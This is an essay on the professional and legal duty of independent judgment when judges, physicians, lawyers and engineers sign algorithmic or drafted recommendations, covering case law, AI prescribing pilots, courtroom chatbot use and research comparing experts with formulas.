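# The Duty of Independent Judgment and the Rubber-Stamping of Algorithmic Recommendations

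## What independent judgment means and when professionals owe it

The law and their professional codes require judges, doctors, lawyers and accountants to use their own judgment when making decisions that affect other people. Many of them now see a computer's recommendation before they decide, such as a score estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a suggested diagnosis, a proposed denial of an insurance claim, or a draft ruling. A recommendation is any output that proposes or strongly suggests a decision. The responsible decision-maker is the person whom law or professional rules hold accountable for the decision, whoever or whatever prepared it. The duty of independent judgment governs what that person does between reading the recommendation and signing it.

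In October 2026 the Utah company Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which software writes first-time prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026), the patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within 10 to 15 minutes the program produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians must each review and approve the prescription before it reaches the patient. Suppose one of them opens a file, reads the prescription, agrees with it and signs. The prescription may well be right, but whether the signature breaches the duty depends on how the physician came to agree.

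### Agreement, deference and rubber-stamping

Independent judgment means reaching a conclusion by weighing the reasons oneself, so that one could have reached a different conclusion and can say why one did not. American labor law contains two careful attempts to define the phrase, though both exist to classify employees rather than to discipline professionals. In *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc.* (2006), the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, had to decide whether a hospital's charge nurses were supervisors. It held that people exercise independent judgment only if they act free of others' control and form an opinion by comparing data. Under the federal rule on exemptions from overtime pay, *Discretion and independent judgment* in the Code of Federal Regulations, exercising such judgment similarly involves comparing possible courses of conduct and then choosing. On either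 definition, the Utah physician has to compare the prescription with an alternative, whether another drug, a different dose or no drug at all.

Three physicians could sign the same prescription for the same patient on a program's recommendation, and the record would show identical signatures even though they decided differently. The first exercises independent judgment by studying the scan and the questionnaire, considering a milder cream and concluding that the program chose well. The second studies the same file, finds the choice between two creams close, and goes with the program's because its choices in similar cases have held up. This is deference, which means accepting a recommendation because one has reason to trust its source. The third has forty files left before lunch and clicks "approve" without reading. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without examining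 whether it is right for the case.

Deference is hard to classify because it can follow an examination of the case or replace one. A program might recommend an acne drug that must not be taken during pregnancy. A physician who has read the patient's file, and would have refused the prescription if the file showed a pregnancy, can count the program's track record as one reason among others and still be judging independently. A physician who trusts that record enough to approve the drug without opening the file is rubber-stamping, even if the trust is well founded.

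The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, is therefore poor evidence of how anyone decided. Nolla's pilot still relies on it. To move to the next stage, in which the program prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A physician who approved every file without reading it would help the company reach 95%. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, said in a statement in Deseret News (2026) that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Such a figure is decent evidence about the program if physicians write their plans before seeing the program's, but it may only reflect a habit of approving if they approve plans the program has already written. Overrides, the decisions that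 depart from a recommendation, are no better as evidence by themselves, because a reviewer who rejected one file in twenty at random would have a respectable override rate without having judged any case.

### Three demands under one name

People who call for independent judgment may want the professional to be free of outside pressure, to think the case through, or to be able to give reasons. The *Bangalore Principles*, an international code of judicial conduct, combine the first two by requiring judges to decide on their own assessment of the facts and free of extraneous influences, inducements, pressures or threats. But a professional can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. A judge with life tenure who is under no outside pressure may take a sentence straight from a risk score. A hospital doctor whose employer wants each file closed within a minute may stay late to think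 every case through.

A professional's ability to give reasons for a decision is an imperfect sign of whether they thought about it. An experienced clinician may examine a patient, sense that something is wrong and order the right test, yet struggle to explain why. A lawyer can ask a chatbot for three paragraphs defending a conclusion that the lawyer never examined. Written reasons used to be fair evidence of thought because composing them required it, but generative AI has made that evidence much weaker.

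Gan (2020), in *Professional Judgment as a Core Ethical Value*, quotes the American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, which requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Lawyers have mostly taken "independent" to mean independent of people with a stake in the advice, such as whoever pays the bill. Gan worries instead about lawyers who hand their judgment to software, which has no stake in the case and doesn't pressure anyone in the ordinary sense. The essay proposes a new general principle for Singapore's conduct rules that would list "input from any relevant technology" among the things a lawyer weighs, alongside the administration of justice and social and economic considerations.

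Software puts pressure on professionals' judgment once their employer backs its recommendations. The NLRB held that a judgment is not independent if detailed instructions, including company policies, dictate it. If a policy fixes the nurse-to-patient ratio, for example, the nurse who staffs a shift has nothing to judge. By the same logic, a hospital that ordered its physicians to follow a program's recommendations would take away the judgment it employs them for. A hospital also pressures physicians to follow the program, though less strongly, if it requires a written justification for every override but none for agreement.

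Independent judgment requires, above all, that a professional think the case through. Pressure matters because it can stop people from doing so, and reasons matter largely because they let someone else check the thinking. A professional who does not yield to pressure and gives reasons, but has not thought the case through, has not exercised independent judgment.

### Why professions impose the duty

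Clients cannot check a professional's work themselves. A patient who could tell a good prescription from a bad one would need a physician much less, so the patient relies on the physician to check it. If the physician merely passes on a program's output, nobody has done the checking that the patient paid for.

Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, thinks that knowing more than the client cannot fully explain a professional's duty, since mountain guides and car mechanics also know more than their customers. She looks instead at why people need a professional. A grave diagnosis or a murder charge can shake a person's sense of having any say in who they are, and an expert who treats them as an object or a child at that moment threatens their standing as a moral equal. She is criticizing *The Future of the Professions* by Richard and Daniel Susskind, who reply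 to worries about losing trustworthy professionals that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome". She grants that the Susskinds have plenty of evidence that professional services are often unaffordable or mediocre. If they are also right about what clients need, the duty looks weaker as the tools improve, which is the main objection to it.

Cases also differ in ways that involve values as well as facts. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale (2019) argues that an algorithm is a way of reaching a given end, while much professional work consists of deciding what the end should be. Whether an orthopedic patient should live with a slight ache, try a drug or do physical therapy depends partly on what that patient minds most, which no amount of data about other patients can show. Pasquale also wrote that attempts to replace professionals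 with software had not had much success in health care. That claim is now dated, since Utah lets software renew prescriptions and issue some new ones. The point about ends holds up better, although a program can ask patients what they want.

Professionals owe independent judgment because someone must be accountable for the result, and a program cannot be disciplined by losing a license. In the New Jersey malpractice case *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a patient died after a doctor prescribed drugs for weight loss. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) noted that a computer program had apparently recommended the combination to the doctor, but that both drugs were available only by prescription. The patient could not get them until the doctor signed. The international ethics board for accountants (IESBA, 2026) holds accountants responsible for their judgments whatever the level of automation, and medical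 boards have taken a similar position on clinicians.

Accountability of this kind makes sense only if the person can change the outcome. The NLRB's definition of directing others' work "responsibly" required both the authority to correct that work and the prospect of adverse consequences for failing to do so. A professional who rubber-stamps recommendations gives up control over the outcome but still bears the blame for it. The researchers Daniel Kluttz and Deirdre Mulligan, quoted by Gan, write that badly designed systems can force people into the same position, unable to exercise control but "bearing the weight and blame for system failures".

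Finally, the law owes some people a hearing. A person who stands to lose liberty or a public benefit should be able to speak to someone whose mind they could change. The *Bangalore Principles* describe judicial independence as a guarantee of a fair trial. If a judge has silently adopted an algorithm's score before the defendant speaks, the hearing cannot affect the decision. This reason for independent judgment is strongest in courts and public agencies. A company under audit has no comparable claim on its accountant. Patients and legal clients fall in between, and Delacroix's argument about moral equality explains why they have some claim to be heard.

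### When the work is too routine to call for judgment

Whether professionals owe independent judgment depends on how much real choice their work leaves them. The NLRB gave the example of a hospital that has one available nurse fluent in American Sign Language and one patient who depends on it. Assigning that nurse to the patient is routine because there is only one obvious choice. High stakes alone do not create the duty. Under the overtime rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a messenger who carries large sums of money exercises no independent judgment, however much a careless one might cost the employer. Skill is not enough either if it consists of applying well-established techniques from a manual. But judgment can still be independent when a superior reviews it, so an official who only recommends a decision may exercise as much of it as the official who signs.

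Utah's officials have disagreed about whether prescription renewals require independent judgment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents renewals as routine, guideline-based "administrative work" that slows clinics down. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked in April for the program's immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years, and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it.

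The board is right that calling renewals administrative skips the step that involves judgment. Most renewals probably do have one obvious answer, but someone has to look at how the patient is doing to establish that a given renewal is one of them. The NLRB drew a similar distinction about emergencies. A charge nurse may work under a policy that details how to respond to an emergency, yet still exercise independent judgment if the nurse has discretion to determine when one exists. But the board's general warning does not show that a physician has to make that assessment for every renewal, or that software would do it worse.

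As a rule of thumb, Gan suggests that a supervising lawyer cannot recheck every line of a competent associate's memo but still owes it a "sense check". The check should be more thorough the harder the work and the more important the matter. Gan sees no reason to treat software's output differently. In an easy case, then, the lawyer need only look long enough to confirm that the case is easy.

### The tools and the pull toward agreement

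How much a professional can learn by examining a recommendation depends on the tool that produced it. An actuarial risk score, like the one before the sentencing judge in *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016), combines facts about a person, such as age and prior arrests, weighting each by how strongly it correlated with reoffending in groups of past offenders. A diagnostic model is trained on thousands of scans or records with known diagnoses to estimate the probability that a new patient has a disease. Claim-screening software compares the codes on an insurance claim with the insurer's rules, or with patterns in past claims, and marks the claim for payment, denial or review. Generative AI builds text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far, so it can produce a fluent draft ruling that cites a case that does not exist.

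Pasquale recounts that older programs applied rules written by experts, whereas machine learning tries many responses and keeps those that score well. A doctor can read a written rule and see that it does not fit the patient, but a learned pattern often provides no rule to read, so the doctor has to examine the patient again.

Professionals who intend to exercise independent judgment still sometimes fail to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking once it is given. It produces two kinds of error. A physician may follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it, or may miss a suspicious mole in a face scan because the program was set up to detect acne and did not flag it. Accurate tools can strengthen this tendency. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every file will find nothing wrong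 99 times for each error caught, and will come to see checking as wasted effort.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping are different, though they often look alike from outside. A physician with forty files to review before lunch may approve a program's recommendations just to finish, without overestimating the program. A biased reviewer may spend ten minutes on a file and see only what supports the recommendation, so telling people to take longer will not necessarily help. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from the umbrella group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, asks accountants to avoid undue reliance on automated outputs, keep an inquiring mind and scrupulously check any source that an AI quotes. Checking quoted sources should catch invented ones, but it will not reveal relevant sources that the program left out.

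## How law and professional codes judge the adoption of another's work

Officials, judges and engineers were signing other people's work long before software began to produce it. Courts and professional bodies developed tests for when such a signature counts, and lawyers now apply those tests to algorithmic recommendations. The tests grew out of disputes over livestock fees, gravel and death sentences, so they do not form a unified doctrine, but they require much the same conduct from the person who signs.

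### The official who must hear but need not testify

In the early 1930s the US Department of Agriculture tried to cut the commissions that market agencies charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute let the Secretary of Agriculture fix rates only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the lawyers' arguments, and the Secretary then signed an order citing "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or arguments and knew the case only from talking with his staff.

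In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order was invalid if, as alleged, the official who issued it had not considered the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Staff could take, sift and analyze evidence, and lawyers could argue in writing, but the official who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence behind them. A statement in the order that he had considered it carefully did not prove that he had, because otherwise an official could satisfy the statute just by claiming to have followed it.

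The Court left open whether the Secretary could have delegated the whole decision to his assistant. It objected that the assistant had heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order, while the Secretary took responsibility but had allegedly heard none of the argument. Similarly, a physician who signs a program's prescription without reading it takes responsibility for a decision that only the program has worked through.

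The Secretary then had to testify, and his account came before the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938. He had kept the record, about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits, on his desk and "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He took home and read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument. He also discussed the proposed findings with the Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of his department that had argued the case against the agencies and drafted all 180 findings. He changed some of the rates and accepted the rest of the draft. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it was, then described it more precisely as "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the bureau's staff.

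The justices assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. They agreed that it was not a court's function to probe his mental processes "if he gave the hearing which the law required". They still struck down the order, because the agencies had not seen the bureau's proposed findings until the final order arrived and so had no chance to contest them. The justices never decided whether reading only parts of such a large record was enough.

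The Secretary set new rates in 1939, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary should never have had to answer. He reasoned that questioning a judge in that way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility" and that administrators deserved the same respect. He quoted the 1938 line about mental processes but left out its condition that the official must first have given the required hearing.

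Together the decisions create a duty that is hard to enforce. The official must weigh the evidence, and saying so does not prove it was done, yet a person who doubts it normally cannot question the official. The government's lawyers had given the main reason for this protection in 1936. Anyone who lost a case could allege that an official had signed too hastily, and agencies might be unable to function if officials had to testify each time. That worry is fair, but the rule also protects officials who were careless.

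The Court later made exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). A court may question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior, or if they left no formal findings. Neither exception helps much against an official who signs a program's recommendation unread. Software can produce formal findings with almost no effort, and a challenger will rarely have proof of bad faith before questioning anyone. The challenger has to rely on evidence visible from outside, such as dates, drafts and whether anyone got a chance to respond.

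### Judges who sign one side's draft

A US judge who tries a civil case without a jury must make findings of fact, and some judges ask the winning side's lawyers to draft them. Such a draft is a recommendation from a source with a known bias. Judge J. Skelly Wright warned newly appointed colleagues against simply signing what some lawyer "puts under your nose", because lawyers naturally state their own side's case as strongly as they can.

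The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A woman sued a North Carolina city for hiring a man instead of her as recreation director. After trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had proved sex discrimination, set out his essential findings, and asked her lawyers to expand them. The city objected at length to the lawyers' draft, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from that draft. The appeals court still distrusted the findings because of how he had prepared them, so it examined the record closely and reversed his decision.

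The Supreme Court reinstated the teacher's victory. The justices criticized judges who copy findings word for word, particularly when the findings assert conclusions without citing evidence. But they wrote that even copied findings are the court's own, and an appeals court may reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous". To meet that standard, the appeals judges must be firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake, not just think they would have decided differently. The justices did not need the remark about copied findings to decide the case, because this judge had not copied. He had settled his essential findings before he saw a draft, and he then heard the other side's objections and rewrote the text. The justices therefore saw no reason to doubt that the findings were his "own considered conclusions".

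*Anderson* is in tension with the first *Morgan* decision. In 1936 the Court said that findings carry legal weight on the assumption that whoever made them had considered the evidence. In 1985 it gave copied findings the same weight without requiring any sign that the judge had done this. It defended deference to trial judges on the grounds that they see the witnesses and become expert at finding facts. Those are good reasons to trust a judge who used these advantages in making the findings, which a judge who signs a draft unread has not done.

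*Jefferson v. Upton*, a 2010 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a much worse procedure. Lawrence Jefferson, whom Georgia had sentenced to death, argued that his trial lawyers should have had him tested for brain damage because a car had run over his head when he was two. The lawyers testified that a psychologist had told them more investigation might be a waste of time, but the psychologist swore he had never said so. By Jefferson's account, which the State did not dispute, the judge privately asked the State's attorneys to write the opinion without asking Jefferson's side to do the same. The judge adopted their text verbatim, including its acceptance of the trial lawyers' version and its discussion of statements from a witness who had never testified.

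A federal appeals court considered itself bound by the resulting findings because the record fairly supported them. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because the statute then in force also removed the presumption that a state court's findings were correct if the court's procedure had not been full and fair. The Court noted that it had never ruled on whether a judge may adopt a draft verbatim after requesting it privately, without giving the other side a chance to criticize it, or when the text contains evidence that the judge may not have read it. It left that question open and sent the case back to the lower courts.

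Copying does not by itself invalidate a ruling. But if a copied ruling attributes testimony to a witness who never testified, the error suggests that the judge did not compare the draft with the file, because anyone who did should have noticed it. An invented citation in a ruling drafted by generative AI likewise suggests that the judge did not check the draft.

Some courts routinely adopt one side's draft findings. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* describes a 2018 study by Jordan Steiker, James Marcus and Thea Posel of death-penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, in which prisoners challenged their convictions after trial. Judges adopted the prosecutors' findings in 96% of the cases with disputed facts. Of the 40 judges with reliable data, 34 adopted every proposed finding verbatim in every case. In Ray Freeney's case, the prosecution submitted 204 findings based on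 more than 800 pages of testimony. The judge adopted them the next day, before the defense could respond, and a federal appeals court deferred to those findings.

Like any agreement rate, the 96% is weak evidence by itself, but the lack of edits is harder to explain innocently. A judge who agreed with the prosecution about the outcome would still probably find something to correct in hundreds of contested findings. The researchers found that some orders even reproduced the prosecutors' typos. In many cases, the record contradicted the findings the judge had signed.

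### Discretion surrendered to a colleague or a policy

English law is less strict about who must read the file. Since *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), civil servants have generally been able to take decisions in a minister's name without the minister looking at the papers. English judges have been stricter with decision-makers who hand their discretion to someone else.

In *H. Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company appealed to the Minister of Housing for planning permission to extract sand and gravel from farmland. His policy for such land was to refuse permission if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture did object, and the refusal letter gave that as the reason. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. The Minister of Housing could consult his colleague and give great weight to the answer, but by treating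 the objection as a veto, he had in effect let his colleague decide an appeal that he had to decide himself.

The Minister in *Lavender* would have broken the rule however carefully he had read the file, because nothing in it could have changed his answer while the objection stood. The same would be true of a benefits officer who studied each file at length but whose agency refused every applicant above a certain risk score.

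The House of Lords set the limits of this principle in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government gave grants toward new industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, challenged the refusal of a grant and lost. Lord Reid held that an authority dealing with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials had listened to British Oxygen before refusing the grant.

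An agency can therefore adopt a cutoff score as its normal policy if it considers arguments for an exception. This is a sensible compromise for an office with thousands of files, but the requirement to consider arguments is easy to satisfy on paper. Officials could meet with every applicant and never make an exception, and a court would have trouble telling whether any of them had been willing to make one.

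### Engineers' seals

Engineers have a more demanding rule. In the United States, a licensed engineer stamps plans with a personal seal, and the public relies on that seal as a sign that a competent person answers for the design. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. Many states draw on a model law that defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign any plan that was not prepared under their direction and control.

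The society's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on anonymized cases, applied this rule in Case 86-2. The chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans prepared by his staff without reviewing each design in detail. He had too many projects to do so, and he thought it unnecessary because he was confident in the people he had hired. The board found his conduct unethical because he could seal others' plans only if he had checked and reviewed them in detail.

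The chief engineer may have been entirely right to trust his staff. The board could conclude that he had breached his duty without finding a flaw in any of the plans or a reason to doubt the staff. Engineers may defer to capable colleagues on many things, but under this ruling they must still carry out the examination that their seal certifies.

In Case 24-02 the board applied the same reasoning to AI. An engineer had used generative AI to draft a technical report and an AI-assisted drafting tool to prepare design documents. The engineer reviewed the report carefully but reviewed the designs only at a high level, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected to the engineer's failure to maintain responsible charge of the designs, not to the use of the tools as such. A program therefore has much the same standing as a junior employee. In practice,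 though, a supervisor can ask a junior employee why a beam is a certain size and learn something from a hesitant answer, while a drafting tool may give no explanation, or a fluent one that has little to do with how it produced the drawing.

### Lawyers and the chatbot in the courtroom

Lawyers routinely sign documents that associates and paralegals have drafted. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1 also requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the association's ethics committee warned that lawyers who rely on a generative AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of verification could breach their duty of competence. It added that lawyers may not leave work that calls for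 professional judgment to the tool alone.

The committee says that how much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of long contracts need not necessarily read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts, and found the summaries accurate. The committee thus allows deference based on evidence, which is more permissive than the engineers' board was with its chief engineer. The difference is defensible because a seal tells the public that an engineer has checked this particular plan, and an error in the plan can kill people, while a contract summary is usually a step toward advice that the lawyer still has to think about.

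Some courts do not allow such sampling. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) cites an order from Gray County, Texas, that requires a human lawyer licensed in the state to use a traditional legal source to verify everything generative AI created or contributed to. The order is easier to enforce than a general call for judgment because it specifies who must check the material and against what. But it is aimed at false statements, and an argument that cites only genuine cases can still be wrong for the client.

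Federal judge Nancy Rosenstengel saw a lawyer adopt unexamined work in her Illinois courtroom in November 2026. She was hearing a disability discrimination case when the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, asked for a moment to answer a question and told her he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up his record. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone Right in the Court Room* that he then typed on his phone after each question and read his answers largely from the screen. When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he readily said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

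In her order of November 30, Rosenstengel accepted that a lawyer might use AI to search the record faster. But she wrote that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court", as Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*. She saw no sign that he had paused to assess whether the answers were accurate or whether the arguments served his client. Even an accurate answer can fail the client by conceding a point that the client needed. Her distinction resembles the one in the first *Morgan* decision, where staff could sift the evidence but the Secretary had to appraise it.

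Rosenstengel did not sanction Applewhite, who told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. She changed her courtroom's guidelines to "reflect what it previously thought went without saying", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026). The guidelines now bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. The ban is easy to apply, but it stops a careful lawyer from using AI to find a page of testimony and still lets a lawyer recite a chatbot's arguments after memorizing them the night before without examining them.

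### What the tests share, and what an outsider can see

Taken together, these cases and rules require the responsible decision-maker to have authority to differ from the recommendation, have access to the material behind it, actually examine that material, and have their own reasons for the result. Not every rule requires all four. *Lavender* was mainly about authority, the *Morgan* decisions about examination and a fair chance to respond, and the engineers' rule about control and detailed review. But a decision that lacks any of the four can be challenged under at least one of the rules.

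An outsider can usually tell whether a person had authority to differ, because statutes, job descriptions and written policies show who may decide what. In *Lavender*, the refusal letter showed that the Minister had surrendered his discretion. Informal pressure is harder to see, because a manager who frowns at every override may leave no record of it.

Access is also fairly easy to check. An investigator can find out whether the reviewer had the full record or only a summary, and computer logs may show whether anyone opened it. In the stockyard case, everyone knew that the transcript was on the Secretary's desk. But access proves only that the reviewer could have examined the material, and a log may record a file as open when no one is reading it.

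Nobody can observe the examination, except in unusual settings like Rosenstengel's courtroom, and even she inferred what Applewhite was thinking from what he did. Indirect signs are much better evidence that an examination did not happen than that it did. A judge could hardly have weighed 204 findings against 800 pages of testimony overnight, but a judge who kept the same draft for three months might have spent that time on other cases. Copied typos and mentions of a witness who never testified count against the person who signed, but the absence of such errors proves little. An edit is somewhat better evidence of thought, which is why the government's lawyers pointed to the rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had altered.

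It is hard to tell from written reasons who came up with them. The order that the Georgia judge signed gave many reasons, but the State's attorneys had written all of them. A record of when the reasons were written helps to show whose they are. The judge in *Anderson* wrote down his essential findings before the winning side drafted anything, so he could not have copied them from its draft.

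## Whether a more accurate tool changes what the duty requires

The main objection to the duty of independent judgment is that a tool may be right more often than the professional who checks it. A professional who then acts on their own judgment will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a colleague who signs everything unread will do better. Suppose the chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans unreviewed had instead reviewed every plan, changed one in ten and made most of those worse. His review would have satisfied the engineers' ethics board but given the public worse buildings.

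### Experts against formulas

The evidence for the objection is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict something, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. An expert can weigh the facts in their head, or a formula can combine them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared these methods, and in practically all of them the formula did as well as the experts or better. In one comparison, an equation predicted better than psychiatric staff even though it used the same kind of vague impressions of patients that they formed in their daily work.

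By 1989 there were nearly 100 such studies, with much the same result. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* and described a series of experiments by Lewis Goldberg, who had asked clinicians to tell from a personality test whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. A rule that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the average clinician and 67% for the best. Goldberg then gave some clinicians the rule's answer for each patient, told them how well it worked and let them use it as they liked. They improved, but every one of them would still have done better by always following the rule.

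In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly even. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts fell further behind when the evidence included an interview.

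A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas an expert may be tired or may give too much weight to a vivid detail. People are good at collecting information and much worse at combining it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to use a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept its answer.

An average edge of 10% is modest, and a good professional could reasonably hope to be an exception. That hope is now harder to sustain in some kinds of work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system of simulated doctors that propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next test by its likely value and cost. The researchers used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated versions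 of such cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, was right in 83% of the cases. Physicians were right in 22% without reference materials and in 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced a score of up to 85% for an earlier version, more than four times the physicians' rate. When physicians could look things up, the system was right a little more than twice as often as they were, which is still a very large gap.

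The comparison somewhat favors the system because a hospital would send cases this hard to specialists or a team, an objection that 박 attributes to the news site TechCrunch. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. But neither caveat gives a generalist working alone much reason to expect to outperform the system on a puzzling case.

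A bigger gap for this question is that the study compared the system alone with physicians alone. It did not test what happens when a physician sees the system's diagnosis and decides whether to override it. Goldberg's experiment did test this, with a much weaker tool, and the clinicians' overrides made the results worse.

### When an override pays

Suppose a tool and a professional working alone each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. The tool is right in 90% of them and the professional in 80%. If their errors are independent, meaning the professional is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the tool is, both are right in 720 cases (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 20 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2). They disagree in the other 260. The tool is right in 180 of these and the professional in 80, so the tool is right in 69% of their disagreements.

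A professional who overrides the tool at every disagreement gets 80% of cases right, the same as without the tool, while one who never overrides it gets 90%. Suppose that in 30 of the 260 disagreements the professional has information the tool lacks, and is right in 24 of those 30. Overriding only in those 30 cases corrects 24 errors and introduces six, which raises the number of correct cases from 900 to 918, or 91.8%.

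| How the professional handles disagreements | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides every time | 260 | 800 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides only with special information | 30 | 918 |
| Also overrides on 35 ordinary hunches | 65 | about 900 |

The last row shows how easily a professional can lose the gain. Outside the 30 special cases, the professional is right in only 56 of the remaining 230 disagreements, so an override on an ordinary hunch is wrong about three times in four. Thirty-five such overrides are enough to cancel the benefit of overriding in the special cases. Someone looking only at the professional's successes would see the 24 errors caught through special information and miss that the overrides as a whole had produced no net benefit.

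If both kinds of error are equally bad, an override is worthwhile only when the professional is more likely than not to be right. The more accurate the tool, the stronger the evidence this requires. At 90% accuracy, the tool is right in 180 disagreements and wrong in 80, so the special information has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong as when it is right. If the tool were 99% accurate, it would be right in 198 disagreements and wrong in 8, and the information would have to be about 25 times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong. There would also be only ten errors per 1,000 cases for the professional to catch.

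Errors are seldom equally harmful. If missing a tumor does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up test, a physician should order the test whenever the chance of a tumor exceeds one in eleven. A physician who follows this rule will override many correct "no tumor" answers, making the final answers less accurate, but will still do patients more good than harm. This holds only if the tool's makers have not already set its threshold to account for these harms. If they have, a physician who adds more caution counts the same harms twice.

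The professional's own opinion is useful even if they never override the tool. When the two agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or 97%. When they disagree, the tool is wrong nearly a third of the time, so a disagreement shows that the case deserves another test or a specialist's opinion. But this works only if their errors are independent. If the professional instead makes all 100 of the tool's mistakes and 100 more, they disagree in only 100 cases, the tool is right in all of them, and no override can help. A professional who looks at the tool's answer before forming a view makes their errors less independent of the tool's, and their opinion becomes less useful as a check.

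### The broken leg

Meehl also explained where special information might come from. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, because he has gone nearly every week for years. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should disregard the formula. Few people in any moviegoing data will have just broken a leg, so the formula doesn't account for it, but anyone can see that the injury makes him much less likely to go.

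The example sets a fairly strict test, because the fact must be one that the tool did not take into account and must bear strongly and clearly on the answer. A physician has a broken-leg case if a patient mentions having stopped a drug that the record still lists, or if the scan in the file belongs to someone else. A feeling that this patient is different does not qualify unless the physician can find a fact that supports it. This is hard on experienced clinicians, whose vague unease is sometimes right, but they can examine the patient again when they feel it, and override the tool based on what they find.

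Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many "broken leg" exceptions, and so depart from it wrongly more often than rightly. They thought that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might outperform it, but nobody had properly tested this. A disciplined professional could therefore achieve the 91.8% in the example, but real professionals may not.

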